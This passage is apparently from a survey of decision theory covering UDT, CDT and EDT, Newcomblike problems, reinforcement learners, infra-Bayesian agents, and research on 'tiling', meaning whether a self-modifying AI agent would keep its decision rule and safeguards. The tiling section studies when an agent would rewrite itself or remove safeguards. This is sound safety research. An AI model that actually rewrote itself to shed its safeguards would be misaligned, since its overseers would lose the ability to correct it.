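Another of his problems involves a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, whom nobody can identify. They meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let x be the share of CDT agents. If all the UDT agents choose alike, they average 3(1 − x) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so they cooperate as long as x is below two thirds. The CDT agents defect, and when the UDT agents cooperate, they average 5(1 − x) + x. When x is 10%, a UDT agent averages 2.7 and a CDT agent 4.6, so in this problem the CDT agents could ask the UDT agents "why ain'cha rich?"

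Dai suggested that philosophers might have taken more interest in this line of work if its supporters had presented it as discovering new puzzles instead of as an advance. He soon softened this criticism in a comment on the post, recalling that UDT had once looked like a clear advance because it handled several problems at once, and that nobody knew then how long the open questions would stay open. Another researcher replied that work on learning agents had since made considerable progress, and that it supported the intuition behind UDT even if none of the old formal versions was right. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open. Demski's 2026 defence of UDT in *Coherent Care* also leaves open which mathematical truths a prior should contain.

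## Treating the policy as a variable the agent does not predict

An agent could avoid spurious counterfactuals by leaving its own program out of the calculation. Benson-Tilsen points out that this is possible when the payoff depends only on the action. The agent could then prove what an agent with each possible policy would earn.

In the 5-and-10 problem, one such policy is a one-line program that always takes the $10. Arithmetic proves that this program gets 10 and, if arithmetic is consistent, can't prove any other payoff for the program. A similar one-line program takes the $5 and gets 5. The agent compares the two payoffs and takes the $10, without needing a chicken rule or a special search order. It can know beforehand that it will take the $10, because knowing this doesn't change what the other program earns.

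Benson-Tilsen accepts that this method evaluates policies correctly, but he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction, so he didn't use it. A search over policies requires the world's program to have a marked place where each policy can be inserted. If the only marked place in Newcomb's problem is the agent's own choice, the agent will treat the forecast as fixed and take both boxes. A designer who knows how the predictor works can mark the forecast as well, and the agent then takes one box. In Dai's theory, however, the agent was supposed to find those places itself.

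An agent that treats its policy as a variable it does not predict looks at its problem from outside, like the evaluator that *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* proposes for the smoking lesion. To evaluate taking both boxes, it calculates how well a different agent that takes them would do, rather than how well it would have done by taking them itself.

### An agent that may be the simulation

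CDT can also reach the best policy if the agent suspects that it is the predictor's simulation, as in the earlier example with even odds. Let s be the probability it gives to this, and suppose it cares about the real agent's winnings even if it is only the simulation. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and costs $1,000 if it is real, so its average advantage is

1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s) = 1,001,000s − 1,000,

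which is positive when s exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A very slight suspicion is therefore enough. If the agent cared only about money that it would receive itself, a simulation would have nothing to gain, and the agent would take both boxes whatever s was.

The value of s, the probability that the agent is the simulation, depends on how the predictor works and on a dispute about probability. Cooper and colleagues model a 75% predictor as one that tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at one half and divide it equally between the simulation and the real agent, so s is 1/4. "Thirders" assign equal probability to the three possible positions (real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails) because each has the same expected number of copies, so s is 1/3.

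Both would one-box here, but they can disagree about weaker predictors. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability x and otherwise fills the box at random, so its accuracy is (1 + x)/2. For thirders, s is x/(1 + x), and one-boxing is better when x exceeds 0.001. The accuracy is then above 0.5005, which is also EDT's threshold. For halfers, s is x/2, and the accuracy has to exceed about 0.501. A halfer facing a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5007 would take both boxes, although one-boxing is the better policy.

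The thirders' rule works whenever the predictions come from exact copies of the agent. *In memoryless Cartesian environments* (Taylor, 2016) showed that in such problems, CDT can endorse every policy UDT could choose, provided the agent uses the thirders' probabilities. ("Cartesian" means the model keeps the agent separate from the world, and "memoryless" means the agent responds only to its current observation.) A reader pointed out that Piccione and Rubinstein had included this result in their paper on the absent-minded driver.

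Cooper and colleagues extend it to predictors and twins that are not exact copies. They describe the link by a dependence function F, which gives the other party's probability of each act for every policy the agent might have. "Endorse" has a specific meaning here. CDT endorses a policy if an agent that expects to follow it can't do better by changing a single act. The results depend on the shape of F:

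| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients | A finite number of simulations reproduces the dependence exactly, and CDT endorses the best policy |
| Continuous | Simulations can approximate the dependence as closely as one likes, and some of the policies that CDT endorses in these approximations approach a best policy |
| Differentiable | Suitable beliefs make CDT endorse the best policy, without a model in which simulations reproduce the whole dependence |
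| Discontinuous | In at least one problem, no reasonable beliefs make CDT endorse the best policy |

Polynomials appear because a predictor that runs N simulations and reacts to their choices will respond with probabilities that are polynomials of degree at most N in the agent's own probabilities. "Reasonable" beliefs meet two conditions. First, if an exact copy of the agent might exist, the agent must give some probability to being that copy and must think that its own choice makes the copy more likely to choose the same. Second, the agent must give zero probability to being in a situation that never occurs. The positive results also assume that the other party randomises independently each time it acts, and Cooper and colleagues show that the results need this assumption.

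### Which policies CDT endorses

These theorems guarantee that the best policy is among those CDT endorses, but there may be others. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, Theodora. A drug wipes Theodora's memory, so she makes her decision twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

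F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in the same way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion and did what the majority did five times out of six. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation. Her average payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², and CDT endorses three policies:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Average payoff |
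|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The third policy is the best available and the second is the worst. CDT endorses the second because a small change in either direction barely affects the payoff. It also endorses defecting, because if Dorothea expects to defect, a single simulation that cooperates can't change the majority, so cooperating can only lower her payoff. The situation resembles the button game, and Taylor likewise compares it to a poor equilibrium in a team game.

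The agent therefore still has to predict itself under this approach. An agent using CDT must assume some policy before it can evaluate an act, and if it starts with the wrong assumption, it may find that assumption confirmed. UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing whole policies, and UDT 1.0 also avoids it when the outcome depends on a single output.

The beliefs are also hard to accept as beliefs. Cooper and colleagues note that if the twins in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, an agent that considers only positions matching what it sees will conclude that it can't be the other twin, and CDT may then fail to endorse cooperation. To get the better result, the agent has to give some probability to being the twin whose shoes it isn't wearing. Many sets of beliefs also justify the same policy. In a second version of Dorothea's problem, no finite number of simulations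 reproduces Theodora's behaviour exactly. One valid set of beliefs gives Dorothea a probability of 2/3 of being at one of Theodora's decisions, another gives her 5/6, and both support cooperation. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, but Dorothea could not determine from any observation which of these two figures is right.

Their standard for the best policy is itself evidential, since it conditions on the agent's policy. A causal standard can give a different answer. If the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, committing to one box later does not affect the prediction, so CDT would recommend committing to two boxes.

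### What value-based learners settle on

All these calculations assume a known link between the agent's policy and the world, but an agent might instead discover the link by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how standard learning methods behave when the world responds to the learner's policy. It gives the example of a driverless car. If the car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, and other drivers don't know which days, the trial may favour careful driving. But once people know such cars always drive carefully, they cut in front of them more, and journeys take longer.

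The standard model of learning from rewards is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the policy. It consists of:

- a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, π), which gives the next state, possibly at random, when an agent with policy π takes action a in state s;
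- a reward function R(s, a, s′, π), which gives the reward for that step, where s′ is the next state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

A policy here gives the probability of each action in each state. The outcome can depend on these probabilities as well as on the action the agent draws.

Newcomb's problem needs only one state. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. Bell and colleagues put 5 in the clear box, and their predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are then

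one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

For any fixed policy, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, yet the best policy is always to one-box.

A value-based learner estimates the future reward from each action and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles down, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one in which every action used has the highest expected reward for an agent with that policy. Under any other policy, the learner would eventually find a better action and switch to it. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that settles down therefore makes the same choice as CDT, even though it has no concept of causation, and gets 5 per round instead of 10.

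This result depends on the learner continuing to try both actions and on the predictor forecasting the learner's probabilities. If the learner stops trying one action, its estimate for that action may stay wrong, and it could settle on one-boxing. If the predictor instead forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. With an accurate enough predictor, the learner would then find that one-boxing pays more.

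Some learners never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues consider two common types of learner. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but has a small and shrinking chance of trying another. A softmax learner can take any action but is more likely to take those with higher estimated values, and its choices become less random over time.

| Problem | Ratifiable policy | Result |
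|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Each city with probability 1/2 | An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring can't converge |
| The same, but meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0 | Aleppo with probability 2/3 | A softmax learner usually converges in simulations if its randomness decreases slowly enough |
| "Repellor Problem", with three actions | Each action with probability 1/3 | A softmax learner almost surely doesn't converge |
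| Rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a loss costs ten times what a win earns | Each action with probability 1/3 | Both types keep oscillating in simulations, but Bell and colleagues have no proof that they always do |

In Death in Damascus, the ε-greedy learner always has a favourite city, and Death goes there. As the estimate for that city falls, the learner switches to the other one, and Death switches too. The learner nearly always meets Death, whereas it could escape half the time by choosing at random. In the Repellor Problem, if a softmax learner's policy is close to the ratifiable one, further learning moves it away. Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it.

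A learner could instead estimate the value of each policy. In Newcomb's problem the average reward is 5 + 5p, so the learner would increase p to 1. This is the learning counterpart of Benson-Tilsen's search over policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners come to choose the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. They think the approach avoids the failures above in principle, though nobody yet knows how practical it is.

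### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism makes the policy part of the agent's model of the world. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its originators, explained the motivation in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent itself, and none can completely describe a world that contains the agent. Kosoy treats self-reference as a special case of a more general problem, that the true world may not be among the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore uses hypotheses that leave some questions open, each of them a set of probability distributions, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. In *Belief functions and decision theory*, the set depends on the policy, so the agent can represent a world that reacts to what the agent would do.

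*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows how this works with a perfect predictor. The state of the world includes the policy that Omega has predicted, and the agent has no probabilities for what this policy is. If the agent does something that the predicted policy would not do, the model treats this as a contradiction and counts it as the best possible outcome. A pessimistic agent looks for the worst case, so it ignores contradictions. In Newcomb's problem the possibilities are:

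| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | contradiction | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Using the same method, it also pays in counterfactual mugging and refuses the kind of extortion that an EDT agent gives in to. Like the chicken rule, the method handles predictions that the agent would make false, but it does not have the agent defy them.

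The method fails in the transparent boxes problem when Omega considers what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. The best policy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Suppose Omega has wrongly predicted that an agent with this policy would always take both. The large box is then empty, so the agent takes both. Because it never sees the large box full, it never contradicts the prediction, and $1,000 remains a possible outcome in the model. A policy of always taking both boxes has the same worst case. The agent is therefore indifferent between a policy that would earn $1,000,000 and one that would earn $1,000.

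Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The clear box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. The agent chose a probability p of one-boxing from a list of candidates. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, read p and forecast one-boxing with probability

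p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor thus forecasts one-boxing with probability p, and one with an accuracy of 0.5 guesses at random. The agent's average payoff is ten times this probability plus 1 − p for the clear box, which simplifies to

11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

The payoff rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls if α is below it.

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one box | Always both boxes | Best policy |
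|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 | both boxes |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 | any |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 | one box |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 | one box |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

The Newcomb result is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism, because the agent's world model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting, and the agent doesn't update its model. There is also no uncertainty for the worst-case rule to guard against. Any program that picked the policy with the highest average payoff would also have one-boxed. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes for the correct reason and EDT for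 a wrong one, but an experiment in which both make the same choice can't test this.

The worst-case rule matters for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge in one of the paper's other experiments. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and the one with the higher reward may carry a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian learners' prior put that share at 1%, their median shortfall from the best policy was about 600, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian learners' prior reflected this, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short by 39.6 because of its caution, compared with 0.4 for the better Bayesian learner.

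### Who supplies the link between policy and payoff

If an agent is told the payoff of every policy, self-knowledge does no harm. Even if the agent has its own source code and a proof of which policy it will choose, the payoffs of the other policies remain well-defined. A consequentialist agent can therefore be well-behaved without limits on its self-knowledge, at least when it doesn't have to work out those payoffs by reasoning about its own program.

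But for most of these agents, someone else has already worked out how the world depends on the policy. Benson-Tilsen's alternative requires marked places in the world's program, Cooper and colleagues start from the function F, and Aryal and colleagues write the predictor's formula into the world model. Taylor says that applying the 2016 result to Newcomb's problem first requires identifying Omega's simulation as a copy of the agent. A comment on *CDT EDT UDT* raises a similar concern, that such models encourage people to think of agents as separate from the world. Specifying the dependence in advance is a reasonable simplification for a designer with one well-understood problem to solve. For an agent that has to find its own copies and predictors, it treats the self-knowledge question as already answered.

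Learning offers a partial answer. An agent that tries different policies and records what each one earns can discover that a predictor is responding to it, even if it couldn't recognise the predictor's program as a copy of its own. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* argues that when Newcomb's problem is repeated, a learner whose hypotheses include the right model of it must come to one-box in order to do nearly as well as possible. Both kinds of learning need a problem that recurs, but in Nesov's counterfactual mugging Omega never returns, so the agent cannot try another policy.

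When a problem occurs only once, the agent has to work out the payoffs by reasoning, which brings back the earlier difficulty. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that has already calculated the forecast will list the same box contents for every policy, unless it recognises that a different policy would have led to a different forecast. Taylor leaves open how to extend the 2016 analysis to this case.

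## Whether the agent would keep its own decision rule

An agent that can edit its own program can choose how it will make later decisions. A decision theory is stable if an agent that follows it and can rewrite itself would not want to follow a different one. Stability is close to dynamic consistency, because an agent that expects its later self to abandon its plan has a reason to change that later self while it can. Some people call a stable theory "consistent", but this use of the word is unrelated to whether a formal system proves a contradiction.

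In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares treat stability as a test of a decision theory. They expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, and think it would be strange if people had to hide decision theory textbooks from their loved ones to keep them from learning the correct theory and doing worse. A causal decision theorist can answer that rewriting oneself is an act like any other, and that CDT rightly recommends it when doing so has better consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares give CDT some credit for exposing its own flaws, but doubt that a theory can be the standard of rational choice if it recommends abandoning it as soon as possible.

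### Why causal decision theory is unstable

Suppose a CDT agent learns that a predictor will scan its program at midnight and offer it Newcomb's boxes in the morning. The predictor is right 99% of the time. If the agent leaves its program alone, it will take both boxes and can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. If it rewrites itself as a one-boxer before midnight, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Because the rewrite changes what the scan finds, the extra money is a causal effect of rewriting, so the agent's own rule leads it to give up that rule.

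A CDT agent does not replace its decision rule with UDT, because it still has no reason to one-box for a predictor that has already scanned it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case, retro-blackmail, in which this hurts the agent. A researcher blackmails the agent only if she expects it to pay, and she bases her forecast on the agent's original source code. A CDT agent won't rewrite itself to refuse, even if it gets the chance before she obtains the code. She will examine the original program, which makes its own decision about whether to rewrite itself, and CDT treats that decision as independent of the agent's. An agent that considered logical consequences would reason that if it made the change, the original program would too, and the researcher would foresee a refusal.

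CDT does not recommend making this change or adopting any other rule that would later lead to it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a self-modifying CDT agent would never reach a satisfactory theory, and they think EDT is unstable for similar reasons.

UDT looks safe from this problem because it already does what the agent would have wanted to commit to. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues set out to turn this intuition into a theorem, and they knew of no published version. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them, by analogy with a tile that repeats across a floor. Their interest comes from AI safety, since safeguards do not make a system safe if it would remove them when it could.

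Earlier work on tiling considered agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent can rely on its successor's proofs only if it can show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, Löb's theorem rules this out for nearly every sentence. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues avoid it by using expected utility, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. (Troll Bridge shows that the theorem can still harm an agent with probabilities if it is certain of everything that arithmetic proves.)

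### Effective policies and the first theorem

Demski and colleagues mark some actions as self-modifying. Each of these forces the agent's responses to certain other observations, and each has a harmless double that looks the same from outside. For example, the double of altering one's circuits with a soldering iron is pretending to alter them. To find the effective policy, they replace every self-modifying action with its double and write the forced responses directly into the policy, repeating this until no self-modification is left.

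Take Parfit's hitchhiker, and suppose the traveller can rewrite himself in the desert:

| Observation | Policy with self-modification | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| In the desert | Rewrite the response to town as "pay" | Pretend to rewrite it |
| In town | Refuse | Pay |

Both policies lead to the same outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues assume that every policy has exactly one effective policy. This rules out endless loops of self-modification and pairs of changes whose result depends on their order. They also assume that every modification works as intended.

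Their main assumption, policy fairness, is that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. With eff(π) for the effective policy of π:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π\* = π₁) = E(u | π\* = π₂).

The first theorem states that under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

1. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification. Its effective policy, eff(π), includes none.
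2. Since eff(π) has nothing left to replace, it is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective behaviour.
3. By policy fairness, they have the same expected utility. So for every self-modifying policy, there is one without self-modification that is just as good.

If the driver judges correctly 99% of the time, both of the traveller's policies are worth $989,010. He gains nothing by rewriting himself, because he can adopt the policy of paying. A CDT traveller faces the same payoffs but knows that he will refuse to pay once in town, so he would rather rewrite himself. The theorem therefore depends on UDT 1.1 choosing a whole policy, as well as on fairness. The theorem allows ties, so a UDT 1.1 agent might still rewrite itself, but only in a way that it expects to do equally well.

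Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles the whole policy, so the later self has nothing left to decide and the earlier self never has to decide whether to trust it. They want a theorem that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which says that an agent must be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. Demski remarks in *Seeking Collaborators* that it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can foresee. He makes the same complaint about reflective oracles, an earlier device for letting agents have probabilities about themselves, because they let a computation look ahead to the output of any other computation, including itself.

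### Trusting a later choice

UDT 1.0 picks each response separately, so it still has real decisions to make later. It can also fail to coordinate its responses, which gives it a good reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming policy coordination, which means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each response in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's response when considered separately.

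The button game violates this assumption if the agent expects to press red on its other turn. Pressing green twice is then the better policy, but pressing green looks worse when each turn is considered alone.

If policy fairness and policy coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did. Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy would be just as good overall. Coordination then implies that the double that replaces the self-modifying action would look at least as good as that action, which contradicts the strict preference.

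The coordination assumption does nearly all the work here. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions that make the agent reason about how it will choose:

| Assumption | What it requires | What the agent must know about itself |
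|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each self-modifying action changes one response, to a different observation, and can't install another self-modification | Nothing |
| Fine-grained fairness | Rewriting a response is worth the same as pretending to rewrite it when the policy already contains the new response | Nothing about what it will choose |
| Faith in joint argmax | Knowing only that its later response will be the one from the best combination, the agent expects to do at least as well as if it knew which response that was | How good its later choice will be, but not what it will be |
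| Action coordination | The later response that is best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best combination with the present response | That its separate choices will fit together |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule | The rule, but not what the rule returns |

The proof compares rewriting a later response with leaving it alone:

1. By fine-grained fairness, rewriting the later response is worth the same as pretending to, given that the agent will make the new response anyway.
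2. That can't be worth more than the best combination of a later response and a present response without self-modification.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well if it makes the best present response and knows only that the later response will come from the best combination.
4. By action coordination, that later response is the one UDT 1.0 will choose by itself.
5. The agent is already certain that it will choose this way, so the condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best present response without self-modification, and rewriting can't beat it.

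The assumption about coordination is weaker than the one in an earlier version of the proof, which required that learning one response never changes which other response is best. In the button game, an agent that thinks its other turn is equally likely to be red or green values green at $5 and red at $2.50. The newer assumption holds here because green is best by itself and also belongs to the best pair. The older assumption fails because learning that the other turn was red would make red the better choice.

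### What the theorems assume about self-knowledge

All three theorems use expected utilities conditional on what the agent does, so they also assume that the agent does not already know its policy in detail. If the agent is certain that it won't rewrite itself, there is nothing to compare. The theorems therefore assume away the problem of excessive self-knowledge.

The third theorem also requires an agent that cannot complete its own calculations, because an agent that knows its decision rule, its own expected utilities and everything that follows from them can work out what it will choose. Yet the faith assumption requires the agent to know in advance how good the result of those calculations will be, or else to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it "almost a violation" of the Vingean principle.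 *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed manuscript, attempts to weaken the assumption so that the agent's errors only have to shrink to zero on average as it learns.

Demski and colleagues describe their results as "mathematical sketches". A realistic theorem would have to cover an agent that changes its mind by thinking as well as by observing. They suggest making the agent's policy respond to all its current beliefs instead of to an observation. In logical induction, a sentence listing all the agent's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it has yet assigned a probability, so the agent has no probability for being in that state of belief. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified version that supplies these probabilities, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that it can lead to a good theorem.

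They also expect some limits on self-modification to remain. A learning agent can't find out from experience whether a permanent change to itself was wise, because it never reaches a point at which it has seen all the consequences.

### Does fairness exclude too much?

Any argument that a UDT agent would keep its own decision rule needs some assumption like fairness. For example, an inspector could read an agent's code, fine it $50 if it chooses by comparing policies, and then let it pick between a $5 note and a $10 note. A UDT agent takes the $10 and loses $40 overall, while a one-line program that takes the $10 gains $10. If the UDT agent can rewrite itself before the inspection, it should become the one-line program. Demski and colleagues regard it as fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it can walk somewhere else, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++.

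Agent Simulates Predictor is harder to dismiss because its predictor doesn't penalize any particular decision procedure. The problem still violates policy fairness, since two programs that both take one box can get different amounts. A UDT agent that expected to face this problem would have good reason to rewrite itself as a program that obviously takes one box.

Fairness also excludes the time and electricity an agent uses to think. An agent that would save either by simplifying its code has a motive to do so that the theorems leave out, so they don't settle whether an agent would delete the chicken rule. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) uses a related assumption, that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depend on how it has modified itself. It calls this reasonable if the agent's internals are secure enough that what the agent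 observes can't depend on the modification. Policy fairness is more permissive because it lets predictors respond to what the agent would do, but not to how easily they can predict it.

The assumption thus excludes many realistic problems. The theorems still show that if a UDT agent coordinates with itself, any motive to rewrite itself has to come from the resources its reasoning uses or from how others react to that reasoning. A CDT agent, by contrast, would want to rewrite itself even in a perfectly fair world.

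Demski followed this work with a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he describes in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026) as an incremental improvement. The first paper treats self-modifying actions as a separate class of actions that always work and have known effects. In the second, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, because a robot can damage its circuits through actions that aren't meant to modify them.

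### Agents that update on some things

An updateless agent often acts as if it had updated. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and, on tails, gives the agent $100 if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, an agent using UDT 1.1 pays when the probability of heads, given those tosses, is below 10/11. Ten heads in ten tosses raise that probability to 11/12, so the agent refuses, as if it had updated on the practice tosses. If Omega instead averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent pays regardless of what it saw.

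In *Geometric UDT*, Demski considers a case where this isn't enough. The designers of a powerful AI don't know whether humans value puppies or rainbows, and give each hypothesis a probability of one half. The AI will learn which is true within seconds. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If the utility under each hypothesis depends only on the world where that hypothesis is true, the best policy is to find out and act accordingly, which is worth 95 on average.

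But people may also care about what would have happened in the other world. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". Someone might hold them without believing that other worlds are real, for example by caring about patterns in a mathematical structure whether or not anybody ever builds it. Suppose that, under either hypothesis, humans care about the two worlds equally. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing otherwise, an average of 100. Learning what humans value and acting on it is still worth only 95, so UDT makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

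Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise, it picks the policy π that maximises the product of their gains over this fallback policy, π₀:

∏ₕ [E(u | π, h) − E(u | π₀, h)],

where h runs over the hypotheses. This is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. (One reader noticed that two losses also multiply to a positive number, so the rule has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis worse off.)

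With Demski's numbers, neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the agent follows the fallback. To see a bargain, suppose that rainbows are three times as easy to make in the world where humans value puppies:

| Rule | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT: rainbows in both worlds | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Updating: each world gets what its humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
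| Geometric UDT | 200 | 120 | 160 |

Geometric UDT makes only puppies in the rainbow-valuing world and two thirds rainbows in the other. UDT would recommend the same policy with a prior that gives the rainbow hypothesis a weight of 3/13 instead of one half. Demski calls this the fair prior and contrasts it with the agent's honest prior.

How much the agent updates depends on how its designer divides the prior into hypotheses. With a single hypothesis, the rule is ordinary UDT, and the agent pays Omega in counterfactual mugging. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses, because paying would yield less under the heads hypothesis than the fallback does.

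A reader objected that if people care about the two worlds equally under both hypotheses, the agent should simply make whichever thing is easier to produce. Demski replied that the probabilities describe ignorance of people's true values, and that Geometric UDT does better by those values whichever hypothesis is right. This is true compared with updating, but not always compared with ordinary UDT, which would have given humans 400 instead of 200 if they value rainbows. Demski also admits that the method fails if two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product is never above zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer even a bargain that is better under every other hypothesis.

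Geometric UDT is stable by its own standard. If policies with the same effective behaviour are worth the same under every hypothesis, a self-modifying policy can't produce a larger product than one that reaches the same behaviour without self-modifying. But an agent that compared Geometric UDT with ordinary UDT by expected utility under its honest prior would value them at 160 and 200, so it would rewrite itself to use ordinary UDT.
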